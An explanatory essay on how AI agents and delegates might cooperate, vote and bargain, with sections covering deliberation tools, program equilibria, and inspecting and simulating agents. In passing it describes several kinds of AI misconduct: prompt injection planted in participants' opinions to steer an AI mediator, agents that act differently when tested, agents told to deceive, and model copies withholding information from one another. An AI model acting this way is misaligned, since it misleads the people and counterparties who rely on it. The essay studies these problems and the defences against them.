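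When AI agents discuss a decision before voting, some people can have more influence than others even if each person gets one vote. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which agents representing fictional people divided a budget between four priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or asked for specific amounts. Exaggerated demands also helped, but less than honest ones. Users therefore have a reason to make their agents wordy and stubborn. If they all do this, the advantage probably disappears and the discussion gets worse. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of turns each agent gets, but they have not tested this.

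The model an agent ran on also affected its influence. Agents on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. A delegate should represent its user equally well whichever company made it, and its developer should not be able to bias it. If one company's model voted on behalf of 40% of the town, a small change to that model could shift more votes than any campaign.

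Letting people pick their own model may not be enough to keep their agents' opinions distinct. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents join discussions for their users. When agents wrote opinions from what they remembered about their users, the opinions in a discussion were very similar, averaging 0.745 on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one discussion, 36 of 54 such opinions opened with the same words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, had almost the same average, 0.747. Interviewing users about the topic first reduced the average to 0.649, but that figure is based on only 33 opinions.

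The resident must also be able to check her delegate and take her vote back. Habermolt's users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only eight ever revised one. It seems more likely that many of the others never looked than that they were satisfied. Correcting an agent's memory also changes only its future contributions, so a user has to find and fix the old ones herself.

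Checking a delegate's vote is even harder in a secret ballot. If the resident can prove to herself how her delegate voted, she may be able to prove it to someone who has offered to buy her vote. She could instead review the delegate's plan beforehand and trust the voting system to record the vote correctly.

### How well can models predict votes?

A delegate that decides for its user has to predict what she would have chosen. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested this on Americans who had reported in a survey how they voted in three presidential elections. Two models received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and had to choose between the Democrat and the Republican. The last two columns show how far the predicted Democratic share among men fell below the actual share.

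| Election | Voters | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct | Llama 3.1 8B correct | Claude's error for men | Llama's error for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,793 | 82% | 79% | 8.5 points | 12.0 points |
| 2016 | 1,978 | 83% | 82% | 9.4 points | 13.7 points |
| 2020 | 5,141 | 85% | 85% | 10.6 points | 2.7 points |

Both models exaggerated the political gap between men and women, making it two to three times its real size or more. Errors for different groups partly cancelled out, so Claude's prediction for the whole electorate was never off by more than 3.1 points, and checking only that total would not have revealed the group errors.

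Asking Claude the same question several times and taking the majority answer does not correct its mistakes, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced Claude's largest gender error in 2020 by 42%, but leaving out race made its predictions for Black voters much worse. When Qi and colleagues told Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic group, its largest racial error in 2020 doubled, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That error was for Native Americans, and the sample included only 89 of them.

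A real delegate would know more than six facts about its user, but the evidence that this would help is mixed. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models with detailed information about each person scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.746 for models with only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where many models gave answers close to those of people in general.

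*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises more favourable results. Agents built from interviews scored 0.83 on a large American social survey, compared with 0.74 for agents built from demographics alone. In another project with 2,058 Americans, models matched about 72% of people's answers, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. These figures imply that people gave the same answer only about 82% of the time, so even a perfect delegate would sometimes disagree with its user's next answer.

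Few of these studies concern votes on single policies, which a delegate would need to predict if it voted on every bill. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes an experiment, first published in 2024, in which volunteers chose among 67 proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 election. Models trained on some of the volunteers' choices predicted their other choices better than assuming that everyone always prefers proposals from their own side's candidate. This comparison matters because a delegate that only followed the party line would add little to an ordinary parliament.

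### When delegates share an error

Suppose 100,000 residents use delegates in the referendum and 55,000 of them support the ban. If delegates miscast 10% of votes on each side, 5,500 votes from supporters become noes and 4,500 votes from opponents become yeses. The ban gets 54,000 votes, or 54%, and still passes.

Now suppose the delegates cast every opponent's vote correctly but miscast 10% of supporters' votes. The ban gets 49,500 votes, or 49.5%, and fails. These delegates reversed the result even though they made 5,500 mistakes instead of 10,000 and were 94.5% accurate instead of 90%.

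In general, if a share *s* of residents support a measure, and delegates miscast a share *a* of supporters' votes and *b* of opponents' votes, the measured support is

*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*.

When *a* and *b* are equal and below one half, errors shrink the majority but don't overturn it, except by chance in very close votes. Even a small difference between *a* and *b* can overturn a majority. Claude's total error of 3.1 points in 2020 could reverse a vote with 53% support.

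The town could look for such an imbalance by asking 1,000 randomly chosen residents to vote themselves and comparing their votes with their delegates'. With the one-sided error above, about 55 delegates would have voted no where their residents voted yes, and none would have done the reverse. The choice of counting rule may also help in some kinds of vote. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated more than 50,000 AI voters in 363 elections and found that proportional rules made the outcomes and the AI representation fairer. One such rule, for choosing public projects, gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects she supports. This rule would not help in a yes-or-no referendum.

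### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people who do their own talking. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that a team mostly from Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, several of whom had worked on it, describe the procedure:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
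2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the most successful drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
6. The machine writes revised statements in the same way. The members rank them, then choose between the original winner and the best revision.

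The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose two of five members want to lower the age, two want to keep it at 18, and all four rank a trial in local elections second. The fifth member ranks the trial first and lowering the age second. The trial beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one member ranks it first. A further rule covers cases where the pairwise results form a circle.

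Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the machine produced them in seconds rather than minutes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred them at just over 56%. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided afterwards and that the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight than that. The results measure how much people liked a statement, not whether it would make good policy.

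Later work suggests that people and agents can agree too easily on wording. Anthis and colleagues had agents draft rules for groups of AI agents in 1,000 simulated discussions, and each discussion ended at the earliest possible round because everyone already agreed. They then had the agents divide a budget instead, to give them something to disagree about. Low and colleagues used AI models to judge ten ways of producing a joint statement in ten Habermolt discussions. Statements that the agents recognised as their own tended to be vague, and the most practical statement came from a single model told to be specific.

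Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans. Each discussed a budget with four AI agents, had an agent discuss one for them, and gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. They rated the three 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively. According to the paper's summary, representation by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part themselves, as measured by a longer questionnaire. On the simple rating, it closed a little over half. Participants found being represented about as fair as speaking for themselves, though no one in the trial spoke with other humans.

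### Agents in online communities

Participants at a Cooperative AI Foundation retreat recommended starting with low-stakes decisions. Some online communities already use agents in governance. In decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, members vote on shared funds and software rules, often with one vote per digital token they own. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the example of UOMI Network, where agents vote for token holders according to rules set in advance. This is still rare. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 agent projects and found only 10 that described agents as taking part in governance.

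In *DAO-AI* (2025), an agent's simulated votes matched the final result about 93% of the time. This is weak evidence that the agent could represent a member, because if nearly all proposals pass, an agent that always votes yes will match most results too. Better delegates would change little where a few people hold most of the tokens. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a study of two DAOs in which three to five voters could decide most votes, and adds that no current DAO caps the voting power of AI agents.

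In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider proposes that a community write a constitution in plain language and have an AI agent with an administrator's powers carry it out. If the constitution required a two-thirds vote to remove a moderator, the agent would hold the vote and act on the result. Members could then govern themselves without depending on whoever knows how to run the server. Schneider came to this idea reluctantly, because models have biases and can respond differently to the same instructions. A large majority of members might therefore keep the power to overrule the agent.

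### Losing the habit of judgement

A resident who never has to make up her mind may no longer learn enough to notice when her delegate is wrong. Deliberation is also supposed to change people's views, but on Habermolt most of the deliberation happens while the human is absent. People may also fail to learn when AI only gives them advice. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, told NPR that users may leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

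Defenders can reply that most people already know little about most issues. One vote almost never decides an election, so studying the issues gives a voter little influence over the result. In the trial by Anthis and colleagues, people represented by an agent still changed their own preferred budget by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for those who took part themselves. But some of this change may be ordinary variation between two answers to the same question.

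The reply is strongest for small decisions in which a resident would otherwise have had no say. It is weaker for elections in which she would have voted anyway, because the delegate replaces her judgement. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend using agents to amplify people's contributions, not replace them.

### Steering the outcome

A mediator can influence a group by leaving out options. If the Habermas Machine had never drafted the local trial, the five members would have voted three to two to lower the age and might not have noticed the missing option. Critics cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also object that the machine's training and voting rule contain assumptions about what deliberation is for, and that aiming at consensus may limit people's freedom to disagree.

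Participants can try to steer the model too, for example by hiding an instruction in their opinions that tells it to ignore the other side. In a thesis, Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks with data from a British deliberation experiment and found that their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences, including software that detects planted instructions and models trained to resist them.

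Human mediators also choose what to emphasise, and nobody can fully inspect their reasoning. With the Habermas Machine, the organisers can at least publish the voting rule, and the members themselves rank and criticise the statements. This protects members better against a bad draft than against the omission of a good one. Letting them add their own drafts would make them safer. Habermolt lets agents add drafts, and when Low and colleagues compared ten methods, their AI judges rated Habermolt's statements the most representative.

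## What agreements become possible when agents can be inspected, copied or made to forget?

The agreements described so far rely on something outside the agents, such as a court, a register, an auditor or a ballot. But an AI agent is a program, so other programs can read it, run it or compare it with themselves. Its owner can also copy it exactly or restore it to an earlier state. The bakery's agent and the mill's agent made use of being readable when they exchanged code before agreeing to anything. Human negotiators can't be inspected, copied or restored in these ways, so agreements that depend on these properties are the clearest cases of nonprosaic cooperation.

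### Exact copies

Suppose each of the two car companies submits a program that decides whether its cars give way or push in, and each program receives the other's source code before deciding. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games like this in 2004. He called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither company could do better by replacing only its own program.

The simplest cooperative program gives way if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise pushes in. If both companies submit it, each gets 3. A company that submits anything else faces a rival that pushes in, so it gets at most 1. Neither company gains by switching, even though they meet only once and no court or fine is involved.

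*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own clique. It is so fragile that even an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes the original program defect against the new version, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Two companies that independently wrote the same rule would almost certainly push in against each other. They could exchange lists of approved programs, but then people would have to decide which programs to approve and update the lists with every new release.

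Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the lane-change game, that minimum is 1, so both companies giving way is only one of many possible agreements. In another, A's cars push in half the time and B's always give way, which earns A 4 and B 1.5 on average. B has no reason to break this agreement if A's program always pushes in against any program other than the one B agreed to run.

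### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other program will cooperate with it. The wording of that code doesn't matter. FairBot can never be exploited as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

When two FairBots meet, both give way, because of a 1955 result in logic called *Löb's theorem*. The outcome isn't obvious, since each FairBot is searching for a proof about the other, and both pushing in would also be consistent with the rule.

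Löb's theorem applies to proof systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to prove it for every statement.

Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot gives way to the second, and *B* the statement that the second gives way to the first. The argument then runs as follows:

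1. The code of the first FairBot shows that if *B* is provable, *A* is true. The code of the second shows that if *A* is provable, *B* is true.
2. So if both statements are provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" also yields a proof of each statement separately. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is therefore provable.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and gives way.

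A real program has to stop searching at some point, but the result still holds if both programs can search through long enough proofs. The programs can also be written in different languages.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also considers the mirror image of FairBot, which gives way unless it can prove that the other program will push in. Two copies of this seemingly more generous program push in against each other, because the same argument now leads each to a proof that the other will push in. When the mirror image meets a FairBot with the same search limit, the FairBot pushes in and the mirror image gives way.

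FairBot also gives way to a program that always gives way, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by pushing in. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. Their PrudentBot gives way only if it can prove both that the other program will give way to it and that the other program would push in against one that always pushes in. The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

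| | Always gives way | Always pushes in | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always gives way** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always pushes in** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot never earns less than FairBot here. But a company that sent out unconditionally polite cars might think that PrudentBot was cheating it.

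The main practical problem is that these programs need to be able to prove things about their opponents. Cooper and colleagues note that this may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network, such as the language models behind today's agents. Such a network's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers instead of written rules.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead simulate the other program to see what it does. If both do this, they never finish, because each simulation starts another one. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program solves this by cooperating immediately with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move.

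When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs gives way without starting a new simulation. The program simulating it copies this move, as does each earlier program in the chain, until both cars give way. If *e* is 5%, the chain has 20 programs on average.

Now suppose company B submits a program that always pushes in. A's program gives way with probability *e*, which earns B 5, and otherwise sees B push in and does the same, which earns B 1. On average, B gets

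5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*.

If *e* is below one half, this is less than the 3 that B could get by cooperating. With *e* at 5%, it is only 1.2. Pushing in only occasionally can pay at somewhat lower values of *e*, but not at one third or below. If *e* were 0.4, for example, a program that gave way five times out of six would earn about 3.02.

This program doesn't need to understand its opponent, so it also works against neural networks. It responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that it also cooperates with proof-based programs. But each company has to give the other a working copy of its agent. The agent also must not be able to tell whether it is in a simulation, because it could then give way in the simulation and push in on the road.

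With three companies, each program would have to simulate the two others. If *e* is 5%, each simulation then starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never end. Simulating only one rival, chosen at random, doesn't always help. If A sees B push in, B might be cheating or punishing C for pushing in earlier, and A can't tell whether to punish B or C.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Each program can then simulate all the others and still finish, which allows nearly every agreement covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. They also prove that programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all of these agreements without shared randomness.

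### Language models as readers

Early attempts to put these ideas into practice went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly. Language models might do better, since they can judge code without proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs.

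Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read such code in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string.

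That could be accurate enough for cooperation. Suppose each company's program gives way whenever it judges the other to be cooperative, and its judgments are wrong 12% of the time. Two such programs then earn about 2.87 each, while a program that always pushes in earns 1.48 against one of them. For cheating to earn more than cooperating, a company would have to write a program that pushed in but was misjudged as cooperative almost half the time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test doesn't show how hard that would be, because none of the 239 programs was written to deceive a language model.

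In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them nine times, each time after seeing their opponent's previous version. Some agents were told to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The first versions of the programs analysed the opponent's code much more than later versions did, because the agents increasingly relied on the history of play.

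The experiment is weak evidence for cooperation through code, because each pair of prisoner's dilemma programs played ten rounds and could cooperate by simple reciprocity without reading each other's code. Cooperation also didn't always win. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated competition between the three kinds of agent, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximisers displaced both.

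The strategies in Glass are short documents written in ordinary language instead of code, and everyone can read them. In each round, one player either splits 60 units equally with another or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 works out which choice that player's document implies, given the other player's document. "Mirror", which shares with those who would share with it, scored highest of nine strategies at 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Two other models judged the same pairs and agreed with Claude on at least 96% of decisions.

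The ranking depends on which nine strategies Glass included. When two Mirrors meet, their rule is satisfied whether both share or both take, as with the two FairBots. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for the FairBots, but the Mirrors' documents left it open, and Claude, as judge, chose sharing. Glass accepts that this choice is a property of the judge and not of the strategies, so a company relying on such an agreement would need to know how the judge tends to read ambiguous documents.

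The strategies also differed in how they treated unconditionally generous agents. One, like PrudentBot, took from them, on the grounds that they help exploiters. Another protected them by taking from anyone who would take from them. Under strong selection, about 80% of randomly chosen starting populations moved to an equilibrium in which the first strategy survived and the generous agents died out. The rest moved to one in which the second strategy protected the generous agents. A population in which everyone always takes also remained an equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

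### Agents that resemble each other

Two agents might also cooperate without reading any code, because they know they tend to make the same decisions. If both car companies use the same model with the same instructions, a car that gives way has reason to expect that the other will too.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is a good reason to give way. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that, once taken, would give you reason to expect the best result. For near-identical agents, that is giving way. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action causes. One car's choice doesn't cause the other's, so this theory recommends pushing in. The question seldom mattered in practice for human negotiators, who are rarely that alike, but many AI agents will run on the same few models.

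In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of them always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of this change occurred by a score of 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at higher scores. The researchers took only ten samples of each decision, so small differences mean little.

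The models' reasoning was mostly selfish. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they then had to assume what it would do in the remaining cases. This assumption can change which choice earns more. Suppose the car companies' agents have a score of 60%. If the other car always pushes in during the remaining 40% of cases, giving way earns 1.8 on average and pushing in earns 1. If it instead does the opposite of what the first car does in those cases, giving way still earns 1.8, but pushing in earns 2.6. Kundu and colleagues saw models make both assumptions, the first more often.

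Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models which test the score came from. The tests ranged from decision theory puzzles to die rolls and coin tosses, which are unrelated to how an agent decides. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the score came from coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the random tests as noise, but when those tests gave a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People can make similar mistakes. In one study the paper cites, people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

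Models that judged the similarity themselves, after reading another model's answers and explanations, tended to overestimate it. On a test of expert knowledge, for example, they rated each other as similar even though their answers often differed. They almost always defected when the score was calculated from the answers to that test, but achieved about 72% of the best possible result with scores based on moral questions or personality tests.

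A dishonest seller could abuse this by showing the bakery's agent a made-up similarity score of 95% and then exploiting its cooperation. Even real copies don't always help each other. In the simulated organisation, copies of o3 withheld information from one another. It is therefore not safe to rely on agents coming from the same company, or running on the same model, in place of evidence about how they will behave in the deal at hand.

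### Checking which program is running

All these methods assume that the program a company shows is the one that will make the decision. Suppose the bakery tests the mill's agent on 1,000 sample orders. The mill could then replace the agent with a version that behaves identically on those orders but cheats on real orders above forty tonnes, without the bakery noticing.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither side had seen anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides then defect. As with audits, testing deters cheating only if the program cannot distinguish real orders from test orders.

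Even partial information can help agents cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. More information led to more cooperation, except in a few narrow ranges at low transparency. When the programs could read each other completely, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully, although universal defection was still an equilibrium.

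Special hardware could help with the substitution problem. Some processors have a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that runs a program out of reach of the computer's owner and produces a signed statement identifying it. The bakery could use this statement to check that the mill is running the same file the bakery tested. But the bakery has to trust the chip's maker, and identifying the file doesn't show what its billions of learned numbers will do. An inspected agent also can't bind its principal if the principal can bypass it, as the mill could by having an employee cancel the delivery.

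### Selling a secret

Letting others inspect an agent also has a drawback, because it can reveal secrets that lose their value once anyone else sees them. If the mill can read the bakery's agent, it may find the highest price the bakery would pay.

Suppose a food scientist offers the bakery a method for keeping bread fresh. The bakery thinks there is a 20% chance that the method will suit its ovens and save it 10,000. Otherwise, the method is worthless to it. Without seeing the method, the bakery will pay at most 2,000. The scientist wants 4,000, which would be a good price if the method works. She could let the bakery read the method first, but then the bakery would no longer need to pay her. A nondisclosure agreement helps only if she can later prove that the bakery used her method and didn't think of it independently.

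Rahaman and colleagues (2024) and *NDAI Agreements* (2025) propose having an AI agent inspect the information and then forget it, which a human buyer could not do. The bakery sends a copy of its agent into a sealed environment, where the agent compares the method with data on the bakery's ovens. If the method works, the agent pays the scientist her price of 4,000, the environment releases the agent, and the bakery gains 6,000. If not, the environment deletes the copy and everything it has read. Neither the scientist nor the bakery has to trust the other.

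Forgetting is fairly easy in this case because the agent has only read the method and hasn't been trained on it. Removing something a model learned in training is much harder. Here it is enough to delete the copy and its notes, including any logs and backups, and have someone verify the deletion.

The agent's answer can also reveal information about the method. If the bakery could send in many agents with instructions such as "buy only if the method uses rye", it could reconstruct the method from refusals. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. The scientist should therefore limit the number of visits and check the agent's instructions beforehand. The bakery's risk is that the method contains hidden text telling the agent to buy. A spending limit would at least cap the loss if the agent were fooled or made a mistake.

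Two negotiators could use the same kind of room to share information that they would otherwise hide. If a bicycle is worth 30 to its seller and 50 to a buyer, their agents could reveal these figures to each other, agree on 40 and take only the price out of the room. But the room doesn't stop the seller from telling her own agent that the bicycle is worth 45 to her, so the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified remains. The room helps more when the agents can check claims against records that their principals could not have altered. The bakery's sales records might show what flour is worth to it, but there is probably no such record of what a bicycle is worth to someone.

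### Why capable agents might still fight

A conflict that uses up resources leaves the parties less to divide, so there is usually a settlement both would have preferred. Even very capable AI systems could fail to find it for several reasons, and the tools above address only some of them.

Private information is one cause of conflict. Suppose two companies dispute a patent worth 100. Each has evidence that the other hasn't seen, and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning in court. A trial would cost each company 10, so each expects to gain 60 from it, and no division of 100 gives both that much. If their agents could examine all the evidence in a sealed environment and agree on the chances, the two expected gains would add up to only 80, whatever those chances were. The companies could then settle and share the 20 they would save in trial costs.

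Parties may also fail to agree because they cannot make binding promises. A country might accept a peace treaty if it could be sure that its rival would not use the pause to rearm. Agents whose programs can be read could make such promises more credible, but they also make threats more credible. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow alley. If one insists on going first and the other backs up, the first robot's owner gets 4 and the other owner gets 1. If both back up, each owner gets 2, and if both insist, they collide and each owner loses 10. An owner who publishes a program that always insists can expect a rival who reads it to back up. If both owners publish such programs at the same time, their commitments are incompatible and the robots collide, even though neither owner lacked information or the ability to commit.

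Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for the AXRP podcast, objected that in real life people can discuss a dilemma or set up enforcement. Oesterheld mostly agreed, but replied that enforcement creates many possible equilibria, and different parties may prefer different ones. He also argued that capable agents can still end up with bad outcomes. Training may make an agent very good at responding to what others do, but in a bad equilibrium everyone is already responding as well as they can.

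Some agents might also want conflict, for instance because training has made them spiteful or risk-seeking. Disclosure would not help then, because they may not regard the conflict as a loss. Developers would have to avoid creating such preferences.

Rival developers might decide that opening their systems to inspection is too risky while they are competing for the lead. By the time they are ready, the systems may already have made irreversible commitments. Even a system that is trying to do what its principal wants could do this, by committing to a threat before its principal has understood the consequences.

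In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy, the *safe Pareto improvement*, that doesn't require the parties to agree on who should give way. The principals change their agents' instructions so that each principal does at least as well as before, however the agents would have played the original game. The two robot owners could tell their robots to act as if a collision still cost 10, but to stop just short of one and wait for a human, which costs each owner only 2. If the robots would have collided in 10% of encounters, each owner saves 0.8 per encounter on average, and every other outcome stays the same.

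This works only if the robots behave as if a collision still cost 10. A robot that took the lower cost into account would have less reason to back up and might insist more often. An owner could gain by secretly telling its robot to use the lower cost while the other owner kept to the agreement. The owners would therefore need to inspect each other's robots and be sure that the same robots were in the alley.

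## Can several people with different goals share one AI?

Even capable agents can end up in a damaging conflict, like the two delivery robots that both insisted on going first. Their owners could avoid this by sharing one AI and giving it a goal that combines theirs. A joint venture also serves several owners, but its directors have to settle disputes as they arise. A shared AI could work from one objective that already contains the compromise, which makes the arrangement nonprosaic. Two AI systems could do the same by building a successor together and handing over their resources to it, if each could verify what the successor was running.

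### Adding up what people want

Suppose towns A and B share a reservoir. Each town scores every plan for the water from 0 (its worst outcome) to 10 (its best). Half the water is worth 7 to either town, because a town meets its most urgent needs first. The AI multiplies each town's score by a weight, adds the results and picks the plan with the highest total. The two weights add up to 1.

| Plan | A's score | B's score | Total if A's weight is 0.2 | Total if it is 0.5 | Total if it is 0.8 |
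|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | **8.0** |
| Mostly to A | 9 | 3 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Shared | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
| Mostly to B | 3 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| All to B | 0 | 10 | **8.0** | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Shared through a leaky old canal | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The first five plans lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The old canal doesn't, because both towns would do better by sharing the water without the leaks, so the AI never chooses it. As long as both weights are positive, the AI will choose a plan on the frontier, and the weights determine which one.

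The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that under certain assumptions a shared decision-maker has to work like this. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, discusses both the result and its unsettled questions. The theorem concerns *prospects*, plans whose results may depend on chance, and it assumes the following:

- Each person can rank all prospects without going round in a circle.
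- If someone prefers one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of a third into both doesn't change that preference.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed.
- The shared AI's own preferences meet these three conditions too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the AI.

The first three conditions let us give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that a person always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility. The theorem is that the AI's utility is then a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, perhaps plus a constant. If the AI must also prefer whatever benefits someone and harms no one, all the weights are positive.

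The last assumption means that the AI's valuation of a prospect can depend only on the prospect's average utility for A and for B. Each town values a coin flip between two plans halfway between the values it gives the plans, and the AI has to do the same. This holds for every pair of plans only if the AI's valuation is a weighted sum of the two towns' average utilities, plus a constant.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum essay, argues that an AI with an extra term for equality, which many people would like it to care about, may do something that everyone opposes. Suppose the only choices are the old canal, which gives each town 4, and a coin flip for all the water, which is worth 5 to each on average. Both towns prefer the flip, but an AI that heavily penalizes unequal results would choose the canal.

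The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's result has little to do with ethics, because its utilities describe how people choose between risks, which may differ from how well their lives go. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) defends Harsanyi. It starts from a separate measure of the total good and proves that anyone who meets his conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of that measure. Two towns that only want a deal they can both sign don't need to settle this dispute. The theorem helps them by narrowing down the objectives they need to consider.

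### When the AI needs a coin flip

Now suppose the new canal breaks, so the AI can only send all the water to one town or use the old canal. It will send everything to A if A's weight is 0.51 and to B if A's weight is 0.49. At exactly 0.5 the AI is indifferent between the two, so anything could decide which town gets the water. If each town could get an outcome worth 2 by going to court, neither will agree to an AI that is certain to give it 0.

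A coin flip is worth 5 to each town, so both would accept it. But no weighted sum makes the AI strictly prefer the flip, since an average can't be higher than the better of the two results. The towns therefore have to flip the coin before they set the AI's weights, or write the flip into its instructions. They need to do this whenever the point they want lies between the ends of a flat stretch of the frontier. Where the frontier curves, a single pair of weights can pick out the exact point they want. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests adjusting the utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves everywhere.

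People discussing the forum essay disagreed about what the coin flip implies. In their example, one agent wants to turn at least 90% of the universe into paperclips and another wants to do the same with staples. Each has a 30% chance of winning a fight and a 50% chance of winning a coin flip. Some thought the flip solves the problem because the AI it produces is perfectly consistent. Others replied that the two agents' joint preference for the flip still violates Harsanyi's assumptions, and that the flip only hides the violation. The bigger problem in practice is that whoever loses the flip has a reason to demand another one.

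### When the principals disagree about the facts

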